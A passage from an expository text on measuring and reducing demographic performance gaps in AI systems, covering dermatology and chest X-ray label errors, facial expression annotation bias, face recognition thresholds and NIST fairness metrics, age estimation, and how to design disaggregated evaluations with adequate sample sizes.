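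DDI is good evidence that visual labels can be worse for dark skin, but weaker evidence that such labels caused the models' performance gaps. DeepDerm and HAM 10000 were trained mostly on images of white patients, so their training data had few labels for dark skin, accurate or not. A shortage of dark-skin images seems the more likely cause.

The researchers then fine-tuned these two models on 60% of the DDI images and tested them on another 20%, repeating this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm ranked 72% of pairs correctly on light skin and 74% on dark skin, and HAM 10000 ranked 74% and 77%. Both models improved on both groups as the gap closed, and both did better on dark skin than the dermatologists had. Without the DDI images, three training methods designed to even out performance, including the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, had not narrowed DeepDerm's gap. However, the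 researchers had to use image sources instead of skin tones as the groups for these methods.

This is one of the best results for wider collection, but fine-tuning on DDI simultaneously gave the models more images of dark skin, more uncommon diseases, labels confirmed by biopsy, and photographs from the same clinics as the test. Fine-tuning on the same images with the dermatologists' labels would have isolated the effect of label accuracy. Each test also had only about ten cancers on dark skin.

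### Skin tone or skin disease

Later work still finds a gap on average. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, reports ranking accuracy seven percentage points lower on darker skin. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images, in which the model was significantly worse at identifying melanoma on skin types III to VI. Wrong labels in the test are unlikely to explain this result, because biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses.

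Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. They trained a model on two large skin cancer collections of mostly light skin, then used its embeddings to classify new images without retraining the network. Average accuracy across categories was 62% on the original eight types of lesion but 21% on SCIN, a collection dominated by conditions such as eczema and infections. Guessing among SCIN's seven categories would give 14%. On DDI, the difference between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 10 to 18 points across four models. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose model did worst on the darkest.

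The two effects are hard to compare because DDI has two possible answers, benign and malignant, while SCIN has seven. The DDI comparison also had only 55 to 77 test images per group, so a gap of around ten points could easily arise by chance. A check that needs no trained classifier better supports the main claim. Kunwor and colleagues counted how often an image's ten nearest embeddings shared its label. The cancer model's rate was 42 percentage points above chance on its own kind of images and 6 points above chance on SCIN.

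Adding only images of moles on dark skin to a cancer dataset will therefore do little for a dark-skinned patient with eczema. It is unclear how much of the usual performance gap has this cause. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, notes that studies rarely report missed diagnoses by skin type, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of pigmentation from those of the mix of lesions or the way the picture was taken.

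### The same smile on men and women

No laboratory test can settle whether a face looks happy, as a biopsy can settle whether a lesion is malignant. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) instead used muscle movements as a reference. In a standard coding system, a happy expression combines raised cheeks with lip corners pulled up. They used OpenFace software to detect these movements in five datasets, then compared how often men and women with the same movements were labelled "happy". They had first checked OpenFace against 24,600 expert-coded images and found it about equally accurate for both genders.

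The table shows the results for faces with both movements. AffectNet has two rows because people labelled part of it and a model trained on their labels did the rest.

| Dataset | Source | Men labelled "happy" | Women labelled "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| CFD | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, labelled by people | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% |
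| AffectNet, labelled by a model | Web | 90.7% | 93.4% |

All the differences in the web collections are statistically significant, but neither of the laboratory differences is. In the web collections, men were also more likely than women to be labelled "angry" for the same facial movements. Chen and Joo suggest that the untrained annotators of the web images relied on stereotypes, whereas experts had vetted the laboratory images. But each laboratory set has only about a thousand images, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

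To see whether a model learns this pattern, Chen and Joo trained one on ExpW and tested it on CFD pictures in which 36.3% of each gender were happy. The model classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. They then changed randomly chosen labels in ExpW until men and women with the same facial movements were equally likely to be labelled "happy". After training on these labels, the model classified 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men as happy. The new training set also had equal numbers of men and women for each combination of movements, so the label changes may not explain all of the improvement.

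Changing labels at random makes some correct ones wrong, so Chen and Joo also tried a correction that leaves them alone. It adds a loss computed on three photographs at a time, where a and b show the same movements and c shows different ones:

max(0, distance(a, b)² − distance(a, c)² + margin)

The loss uses distances between embeddings and is zero once a is closer to b than to c by the chosen margin, so training groups faces by their movements even if their labels disagree. With one network, this training cut the difference between men and women from 5.9 points to 0.6, while the best of four established methods cut it to 2.9. With a smaller network and less data, it cut the difference from 7.9 points to 2.8. These scores show only that the model labelled men and women "happy" about equally often, which a model can do while being wrong about many individuals.

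### The dispute over chest X-rays

The large chest X-ray archives get their target labels from software that reads radiologists' written reports. A label can therefore be wrong because the radiologist missed something or because the software misread the report.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three archives, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease label whom the model marked "No Finding". In the Boston archive, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. In the National Institutes of Health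 archive, the rate was highest for men and for patients over 80, though some groups were very small.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random error could not explain this, because it should make a model wrongly call more sick patients healthy and more healthy patients sick. Instead, in groups where the models more often called sick patients healthy, they less often called healthy patients sick. The researchers concluded that the models selectively underdiagnosed these groups. They suspected that the labels already reflected underdiagnosis by doctors, and that the models could amplify it.

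Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences between groups in how common disease is could produce the same pattern. In the Stanford archive, 21% of Black women under 40 had the label "No Finding", compared with 9% of those over 40. A model will tend to give higher "No Finding" scores to a group in which healthy X-rays are more common. With one threshold for everybody, it will call more of that group's sick patients healthy and fewer of its healthy patients sick, even if every label is right.

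Bernhardt and colleagues also object that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each archive at random, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. As in the example of the 20 missed cancers, a model that had learned the bias might show no gap, while a fair model would show one. Bernhardt and colleagues argue only that the experiment could not show whether the models were fair.

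A developer can correct for differences in disease rates between groups by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds. But if doctors have labelled the same signs as disease in one group and as healthy in another, the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, is to label the images again.

For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues had a radiologist read 1,200 reports from the Boston archive that the software had labelled "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. Only 64.1% of the labels were right. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients aged 80 and over and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

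This makes the software an unlikely main cause of the gaps by sex and race, and it does not explain why the youngest patients had the highest underdiagnosis rate. Even the age difference may not mean that the software is worse at reading older patients' reports. If it wrongly labels the same share of sick patients' reports "No Finding" at every age, that label will still be correct less often in a group with a smaller share of healthy patients. More importantly, the radiologist saw only the reports, not the X-rays, so the check could not detect diseases that the original radiologists had missed, which is the kind of error at the centre of the dispute.

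Label errors may not be the only cause of unequal performance. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) found further evidence of widespread label errors in these archives, but also examined whether breast tissue, which can leave the lungs under-exposed, makes women's X-rays harder to read. Newer models also perform unequally. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports underdiagnosis rates in the Boston archive that differ by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

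### What better labels cost

Tissue diagnosis gives the most reliable labels for skin cancer, but it requires cutting into the patient, so doctors do it only when a lesion looks suspicious. DDI's benign lesions are therefore unusually ambiguous, and a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary moles. If doctors are slower to suspect cancer on dark skin, the cancers they overlook are never biopsied and never enter the dataset. Collecting these labels is also slow. Ten years of biopsies at Stanford produced 656 usable images. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Daneshjou and colleagues, attributes its small sample partly to the need for expert curation.

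Zhang and colleagues tried labelling chest X-rays with outcomes that hospitals record reliably, such as whether the patient died in hospital or how long they stayed. These outcomes are easy to obtain, but a patient can die of something that no chest X-ray would show.

Having several annotators label each image is more affordable, though it multiplies the work. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) found that the pooled diagnoses of three dermatologists were more reproducible than those of individuals (0.73 against 0.62). Majority voting reduces errors when annotators err independently and are right more often than not. If each of three annotators independently misses 20% of cancers, the vote misses about 10%, but if each misses 60%, it misses about 65%. Voting also helps less when annotators tend to miss the same cancers. After voting, DDI's dermatologists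 still missed 29 of 48 cancers on dark skin.

Human consensus is also a poor standard once models outperform it. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that one model ranked malignant lesions above benign ones 91% of the time, compared with 78% for the human consensus. A test that treated the consensus as correct would count some of that model's right answers as errors.

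A developer who cannot afford to relabel a whole dataset can check the labels of a random sample from each group. The sample should include images with every target label, because a check of "benign" labels alone cannot reveal benign lesions that annotators called malignant. Zhang and colleagues needed only one radiologist and 1,200 reports, but with 200 reports per group, they could easily have missed a difference of up to nine percentage points between two groups. Halving that margin would take four times as many reports. If the check finds a difference, the developer can spend the relabelling budget on the group with the worse labels, starting with its test images, because without accurate test labels nobody can tell whether the new training labels helped.

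## What counts as equal performance: thresholds and measures

Even with accurate labels, a developer has to decide what counts as fair performance. It can mean that a system has the same accuracy, the same false positive rate, or the same false negative rate for every group, or that no group's error rate exceeds a set limit. A system can meet one of these conditions and badly fail another.

Suppose a skin cancer model checks 1,000 lesions from each of two groups, and 100 in each group are malignant (these figures are invented).

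| | Cancers missed | Benign lesions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 of 100 | 40 of 900 | 95% |
| Group B | 40 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 95% |

An audit of accuracy alone would find no gap, although the model misses four times as many cancers in group B.

Even when a model has the same false negative and false positive rates in two groups, a positive result can be less reliable in one of them. For example, if the model misses 10% of cancers and flags 5% of benign lesions in both groups, but cancer makes up 10% of one group's lesions and 1% of the other's, a "malignant" result is correct two-thirds of the time in the first group and about 15% of the time in the second. If the model makes any false positives, the developer can remove this difference only by making the error rates unequal.

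A limit on the worst group's error rate does not measure the gap between groups. With a limit of 15% missed cancers, a model that misses 2% in one group and 14% in the other passes, while one that misses 16% in both fails. The limit makes sense if missing more than 15% is unacceptable for any group, but it allows the first model's sevenfold difference.

The right measure of equal performance depends on the use. NIST contrasts an airport boarding gate with a football stadium that checks visitors against a watchlist. Nearly everyone at the gate is in the airline's database, so the usual error is a failure to match, which means the passenger has to board with paper documents. Stadium visitors are almost never on the watchlist, so unequal false positive rates harm bystanders.

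### One threshold, two mixes of error

Face recognition systems normally apply one threshold to everybody. If a group's similarity scores are generally higher, both for photographs of two different people and for two photographs of the same person, that group will have more false matches and fewer false non-matches.

In an invented example, scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, the average score is 0 for pairs of different people and 6 for pairs of the same person. In group B, both averages are half a point higher. The table gives the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) for three choices of threshold.

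| Threshold | FMR per 100,000, A | FMR per 100,000, B | FNMR, A | FNMR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for both | 3.2 | 23.3 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 4 for A, 4.5 for B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4.5 for both | 0.3 | 3.2 | 6.7% | 2.3% |

With a threshold of 4 for both groups, group B has seven times as many false matches, but group A has nearly four times as many false non-matches.

Real differences can be much larger. NIST gives the example of an algorithm from Innovatrics whose threshold was meant to produce an FMR of 3 in 100,000. The actual FMR was about 1 in 16,000 for men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, 1 in 200 for women aged 20 or younger born in Kenya, and 1 in 72 for women over 65 born in Nigeria.

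The overall FMR also depends on who took part in the test. In the invented example, a threshold of 4 gives an FMR of about 1 in 19,000 if 90% of the pairs come from group A, but 1 in 7,600 if half do. Buyers often adopt the threshold a developer recommends, and NIST warns that the developer may have calibrated it on a different mix of people.

NIST advises operators to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives, as in the last row of the table. This brings group B's FMR down to the intended level without anyone identifying a person's group. But group A's FNMR nearly triples, and the FNMR gap between the groups widens from 1.7 points to 4.4. That may be acceptable for a watchlist, where a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but less so at a passport gate.

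### Separate thresholds

Robinson, Livitz and colleagues, who created the Balanced Faces in the Wild test set, proposed using a different threshold for each group (the second row of the table) in *Face Recognition: Too Bias, or Not Too Bias?* (2020). They found that the best threshold varied between groups defined by ethnicity and gender, and that setting it separately for each group reduced the gaps and raised overall performance.

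In the invented example, separate thresholds equalise both error rates only because all of group B's scores are half a point higher than group A's. If B's same-person scores averaged 6, like A's, a threshold of 4.5 would still equalise the false match rates, but B's FNMR would be 6.7%, compared with 2.3% for A. The system would be worse at telling B's faces apart, and no choice of thresholds could equalise both error rates without making A's results worse.

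A system with separate thresholds also needs information about which group each person belongs to. A passport office may have sex and country of birth on record, but a shop with a camera does not. Software could guess the group from the face, but it would often be wrong about people who don't fit its categories, such as the Ethiopians and Filipinos to whom Khan and Fu's networks gave conflicting labels. Developers would also need a rule for comparing people from different groups. That rule would create a security weakness if an impostor could get the more lenient threshold by looking like a member of another group.

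Separate thresholds also raise legal objections, because they treat two people with the same similarity score differently based on their race or sex. In the United States, courts closely scrutinise any government decision that classifies people by race, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on job tests by race or sex. That ban does not cover passport gates, but in it lawmakers rejected a similar remedy. A defender could reply that a single threshold also treats people differently, since it exposes some groups to far more false matches. Whether a court would accept this probably depends on how large the difference is and whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

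Some researchers instead adjust the similarity score according to where the two embeddings lie in the embedding space, which avoids having to label people by group. But embeddings carry information about race and sex, so this method may not settle the legal dispute.

Separate thresholds can also make a product look fairer in tests than it is in use, because the gaps between groups could be much larger if the product uses a single threshold. According to Linghu and colleagues, ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for measuring how biometric performance varies between groups, recommends one threshold for everyone. Their accuracy figures for Racial Faces in the Wild use a different threshold for each group, chosen to maximise that group's accuracy. They include these figures only for comparison with earlier work and warn that the figures overstate fairness.

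### Three ways to summarise a gap

With two groups, an auditor can simply report both error rates. With eight or fifty, most auditors also want a single number. For groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ, three common summaries are

worst-to-best ratio = max(x) / min(x)

maximum over geometric mean = max(x) / (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Gini coefficient = average difference between two groups / (2 × mean of x)

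The Gini coefficient uses the average absolute difference between all pairs of groups. Perfect equality gives 1 on the first two measures and 0 on the Gini coefficient. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n rates, so one very high rate raises it less than it raises an ordinary average.

Suppose two systems have these false match rates per 100,000 comparisons in four groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean | Worst-to-best ratio | Maximum over geometric mean | Gini |
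|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.61 |
| System B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.75 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.29 |

A has the better worst-to-best ratio, while B does better on the other two measures. But A has fewer false matches than B in three groups and the same number in the fourth, so nobody has a reason to prefer B. B looks more equal on two of the measures because it performs badly for almost every group. Multiplying all of a system's error rates by ten would not change any of its three scores.

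The worst-to-best ratio ignores the groups in between, so error rates of 1, 1, 1 and 8 give the same ratio as 1, 8, 8 and 8. It also depends heavily on the lowest rate, which may come from a handful of errors, and it has no finite value if a group has no errors. The ratio of the maximum to the geometric mean fails in that case too, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

NIST describes the ratio of the maximum to the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient as mandatory under ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, and refers readers to its 2022 report, IR 8429, for details. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard calls for differences and ratios by group but does not prescribe a single fairness score. These descriptions are compatible, because a standard can require several measures without choosing between them. An auditor who reports either measure should also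 report the error rates, because only the rates show that system A is better.

### What NIST's tables report

NIST publishes separate tables for verification and for database searches. For false matches in verification, NIST divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It compares good portraits of strangers from the same group and sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. The table lists the highest and lowest group rates, the three summary measures above, and ratios such as women to men and over-65s to people aged 20 to 35.

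The table for false non-matches compares airport photographs with good portraits and reports differences only by region of birth. It uses a stricter threshold, with an overall false match rate of 1 in 100,000. A buyer therefore can't combine an algorithm's rows from the two tables to find both error rates at one threshold.

Rankings change as developers submit new algorithms. In September 2026, Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* reported new leaders on several of the verification tests but continuing differences between demographic groups. In its December 2025 summary, NIST said that leading algorithms are very accurate but that their error rates generally differ between groups, much more for false positives than for false negatives. It also said that some developers have addressed the differences since its 2019 study.

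For database searches, NIST uses eight groups: men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, so it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. The database holds border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults, and NIST searches it with about 858,000 better photographs from immigration applications. It sets the threshold so that Eastern European women have a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.2%.

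NIST highlights one result in which the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. At that threshold, about 40% of searches for an East Asian woman who was not in the database would have returned a false match. NIST also points to an algorithm whose FPIR for other groups was never more than three times its rate for Eastern European women, so a difference as large as 200 times is not inevitable.

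### How the database changes the figure

The 200-fold difference doesn't come from the algorithm alone. False matches mostly occur within a group, so a person faces more of them when the database contains more people from their own group. NIST (2022) expresses this as

FPIRᵢ = 1 − (1 − FMRᵢ₁)^n₁ × (1 − FMRᵢ₂)^n₂ × …

where FMRᵢⱼ is the rate of false matches between a person from group i and one from group j, and nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the database.

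NIST works through an example with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. The resulting false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 18% for women and 0.8% for men, about 23 times as high for women, although they are the minority in the database. With the same algorithm and threshold but 80,000 women and 20,000 men, the rates would be 55% and 0.2%, a ratio of about 275.

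A rough correction is to divide each group's FPIR by the number of people from that group in the database. The table shows the result for NIST's 200-fold example and for a second example, in which West African women had 19 times the FPIR of Eastern European women.

| Women born in | Number in database | FPIR relative to Eastern Europe | Relative FPIR after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
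| West Africa | 10,675 | 19 | about 50 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | 200 | about 60 |

Before the correction, the difference for East Asian women looks ten times as large as the difference for West African women, but afterwards the two are similar. The correction probably understates the difference for East Asian women, because a search that returns two wrong people counts as one false positive. NIST's slides also give a 60-fold figure but list it for West African women, apparently by mistake.

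An auditor can use the FPIR to estimate how often people searched against this particular database would be falsely matched. The corrected figure is a better guide to how the algorithm might behave with another database. Neither is reliable for every product, because some search algorithms adjust their scores based on the rest of the database or don't compare the face with every entry.

### Measures that disagree

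The choice of measure matters most when a system has to be certified. Fime, a company that tests payment and biometric products, compared 19 fairness measures with academic partners. They concluded that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias, as Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* reported in October 2026. Fime's summary of the research, *When fairness metrics disagree*, says that different measures can lead to different conclusions about a system, and that the right choice depends on the type of bias.

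*Identifying and addressing bias in biometric systems* (Di Manno and Sanon, 2025) describes earlier work at the company that tested fairness measures. Experts altered one demographic characteristic in the test samples by increasing amounts, so that the system did progressively worse on that group, and checked how closely each measure followed the change. Measures that weigh false matches against false non-matches with an adjustable parameter, usually called alpha, were less stable than those without one.

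The weight given to each type of error can change which system looks fairer. IR 8429 describes a measure that, for each type of error, divides the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. It then raises the two ratios to powers that add up to 1, which act as weights, and multiplies the results. Suppose system C has ratios of 4 for false matches and 1.2 for false non-matches, while system D has a ratio of 2 for both. With equal weights, C's result is 2.2 and D's is 2.0, so D looks fairer. If the weight for false matches is reduced to 0.2, C's result falls to 1.5 while D's stays at 2.0, so C looks fairer.

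Di Manno and Sanon favour a new measure without the adjustable weight alpha, based on the difference between the two error rates. Using it still involves a judgement about which error is worse, and that judgement is fixed for every user, even though a bank and a police force have good reasons to weigh the errors differently. Their test is also limited, because a measure can closely follow a bias that researchers introduced into one system and still rank two different systems badly, as the Gini coefficient does with systems A and B above.

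*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of how far fairness measures conflict when applied to the same face recognition model. *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) points out that combining the results for many intersectional groups into one number is also a choice, which developers often overlook. A certifier can make it harder to pick whichever measure, groups and threshold give a favorable result by naming them before the test.

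### When the answer is an age

Some systems give a number instead of a yes or no. Shops and websites use age estimation software to keep minors from buying alcohol or opening adult pages, and NIST tests its accuracy. One of NIST's main measures is the mean absolute error, the average number of years between the estimated age and the true age. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reported in 2024 that the company Idemia had the lowest errors, between 2.4 and 2.8 years depending on the type of photograph. These figures were averages across two sexes and 13 ages.

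Two groups can have the same mean absolute error and still be treated very differently at an age limit. Suppose age-estimation software overestimates group A's ages by 1.5 years on average and underestimates group B's by 1.5 years, and the errors in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. The mean absolute error is 2.7 years for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
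| 17-year-olds estimated at 18 or over | 57% | 20% |
| 19-year-olds estimated under 18 | 20% | 57% |
| 17-year-olds estimated at 25 or over | 1.5% | 0.08% |
| 26-year-olds estimated under 25 | 20% | 57% |

With an age limit of 18, the software lets through most of group A's 17-year-olds and turns away most of group B's 19-year-olds. Group A is worse off if the software is meant to protect children, but group B is worse off if the concern is adults' access.

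The last two rows show a common precaution called Challenge 25, which requires anyone who looks under 25 to prove their age. In both groups, it greatly reduces the share of 17-year-olds who pass. But group A's share is now about 20 times group B's instead of 3 times, because both shares depend on the thin tails of the bell curves. Adults in group B also have to show proof more often.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that mean errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms NIST tested. The company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate in the Challenge 25 test, at 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point, a margin wide enough to make close rankings doubtful.

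The best algorithm also depends on how the buyer will use it. Singal's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (2026) reports that rankings change with the age threshold, the demographic groups, the image resolution and the weight given to different ages. A shop that sells alcohol should therefore look at errors among people within a few years of the legal age, because an average that includes 60-year-olds is of little use to it. It should check these errors separately for each sex and region of birth, and see whether the estimates are too high or too low.

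### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making performance worse for the better-served group without improving it for anyone else. Albiero and colleagues' balanced training did even worse on the IJB-B images, lowering accuracy for both men and women. An extreme case of levelling down is a police system that returns the ten most similar faces from every search, whatever their scores. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then produces false positives, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% in every group and the system counts as equal by that measure.

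If a model misses 5% of cancers in one group and 10% in another, levelling down to 10% in both harms patients and helps nobody. The argument for levelling down is more serious in policing, where an influential group that rarely suffers false matches has little reason to demand a better system. Spreading the errors evenly might create pressure for improvement, but it would certainly cause additional false matches for a speculative benefit. Withdrawing the system until it improves would create similar pressure without those false matches.

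Not every loss for a better-served group is levelling down. In the earlier example with two thresholds, raising group B's threshold increased its false non-matches from 0.6% to 2.3% but also cut its false matches by six-sevenths. This removed the group's advantage on false non-matches along with its disadvantage on false matches. That is a good trade if a false match can lead to an arrest, but not if it only opens a locker.

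Overall accuracy can't show whether a gap between groups closed because results improved for the worse-off group or because they worsened for the others. *Mitigating Bias in Facial Recognition Systems* (2025) presents a method for adjusting a trained face recognition model and reports that it improves fairness while preserving overall accuracy. That is better than a system that performs equally badly for everyone, but to rule out levelling down, a developer has to publish both error rates for every group before and after the change.

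## How to test a system across demographic groups

A disaggregated evaluation reports a system's results separately for each group. The evaluator must make many choices, and two reasonable sets of choices can lead to opposite findings about the same system. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) go through these choices in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, with face software as their main example. They avoid the word "audit", which in other industries means an official examination that also covers procedures and documents, but most people call these tests audits.

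### From the use to the retest

Suppose an employer plans to replace door badges with a camera that compares each arriving person's face with the employee's enrolled photograph. A false match can harm the employer by letting in a thief. A false non-match keeps a worker outside, and a worker who is locked out every week may well feel singled out. The test therefore has to report both rates for each demographic group. The employer should also write down the largest gap between groups it would accept before buying the cameras, because almost any gap can seem tolerable once the money is spent.

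The employer then chooses the groups. Race, gender and age matter because errors that affect disadvantaged people can compound existing injustice. Visible features such as glasses or hairstyle often explain an error more directly. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for intersectional groups as well as single attributes.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations from exploratory ones. A confirmatory evaluation starts with a hypothesis, for example that a face-recognition door rejects women over 60 more often than men of the same age, and accounts for everything else that could produce such a difference. An exploratory evaluation looks for gaps that deserve further study. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known evaluations exploratory, because confirmatory ones are hard to design. If an employer compares forty groups and picks out the one with the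 worst results, that comparison is exploratory, and the employer should test the group again with new people before drawing a conclusion.

The test images must not come from the training data. Reusing an existing test set is cheap, but it may lack some of the groups or the group labels. Images from the web may also lack these labels, and they are usually collected without the consent of the people in them. Records from a system already in use reflect real conditions but rarely include group labels. Recruiting people costs the most but gives the tester the most control. For the office door, the employer could ask staff to walk through the entrance at different hours and recruit outsiders from groups missing from its staff.

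A test of a face recognition system should count every attempt, including those in which the camera found no face. A trial at the real entrance also shows how often a guard overrides the camera, which a test on photographs cannot measure.

Lighting, glasses and pose can differ between demographic groups. For confirmatory work, Barocas and colleagues prefer to test a range of values for each factor, because testing only people without glasses, for example, would miss a performance gap among people who wear them.

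The tester should use the same threshold as the product, and set it before seeing the results, using images that are not in the test set. The tester should report each group's error rates, and each gap between groups as both a difference and a ratio. If the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1% for one group and 10% for another, the gap is only nine percentage points, but members of the second group are ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected.

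After any change to the system, the tester should run the old and new versions on the same people, so that a difference in results can't come from who took part. A developer who keeps adjusting a system until it passes will eventually fit it to that test, so it makes sense to reserve some people for a final check. Outside testers have more credibility than the developer, but they can usually only feed in images and observe the outputs. The developer can test before release and examine each component.

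### How many people each group needs

Five age bands, two genders and ten skin tones make 100 combinations, so a test with 2,000 people has an average of 20 in each. If the system makes no errors on 20 people, its true error rate for that group could still be substantial. The highest rate p that is reasonably compatible with no errors in n independent trials satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

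p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% bound. If the true error rate were higher, n trials without an error would happen less than 5% of the time.

| People tested, no errors | Upper bound on the true error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small groups can also show gaps by chance. Suppose a test covers 100 groups of 20 people, and the true error rate is 5% in every group. About 36 groups would show no errors, and one or two would show an error rate of 20% or more. A tester who reported only the best and worst groups would report a large gap even though the true rates are equal.

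Significance tests can flag false differences between groups and miss real ones. A hundred groups make 4,950 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about 250 pairs would appear to differ even if the system had the same error rate for every group. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, but then only large differences count as significant. Even for a single planned comparison, a test needs about 1,140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%.

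Taking more photographs of the same people helps much less than recruiting more people. If a system fails on someone because of a birthmark, it will probably fail on most of that person's photographs. With m people and k photographs of each, the effective sample size is roughly

m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is 0 if errors on one person's photographs are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. With 20 people, 50 photographs each and a ρ of 0.5, the 1,000 photographs are worth about 39 photographs of different people. A tester who found no errors and treated all 1,000 as independent would put the upper bound at 0.3% instead of about 7%. Face verification makes the mistake especially tempting, since 20 photographs of one person yield 190 same-person pairs.

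One way to get a reliable margin of error is to resample people instead of photographs. The tester draws people at random from the test set, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the gap between groups using all of their photographs. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the gap varies depending on which people are in the test set. Barocas and colleagues also recommend regression models that allow for several observations of each person, though these rely on assumptions about the data that may not hold.

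### Borrowing information from other groups

Testers often drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". A model that pools information across groups can avoid this. *SureMap* (2024) describes two extremes that such a model has to balance. An estimate based only on a group's own results is right on average but varies widely when the group is small. Using the overall error rate for every group gives a stable estimate, but it is wrong for any group that differs from the average.

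Suppose a system makes 3 errors on 20 people in one group (15%) and has a 4% error rate overall. A model that gives a weight of one quarter to the group's own result and three quarters to the overall rate would estimate the group's error rate at about 6.8%. The group's own result should get more weight as more of its members take part.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates performance for each group partly from results for groups that share some of its characteristics. For example, this method can estimate the error rate for dark-skinned women over 60 partly from the results for other women, other people over 60 and other people with dark skin. The paper reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and considerably better accuracy than estimating each group separately.

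A system may perform worse on people with a combination of traits than its results for each trait suggest, as Buolamwini and Gebru's audit found for darker-skinned women. Pooling tends to pull the estimate for such a group towards those for other groups, which makes the gap look smaller. A careful tester therefore publishes the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and recruits more people wherever the two disagree.

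### FHIBE: a test set built on consent

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is the most thorough attempt so far to build a public test set by recruiting people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Data collection companies recruited the participants, who sent in photographs of themselves and could include old ones.

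Everyone pictured signed a consent form written to meet European data protection law. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. If someone withdraws, Sony AI removes their images, tries to replace them with similar ones, and tells users to delete the old version of the dataset. The recruiting companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and median pay for the people pictured was 12 times that minimum. Software painted over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and staff checked every image.

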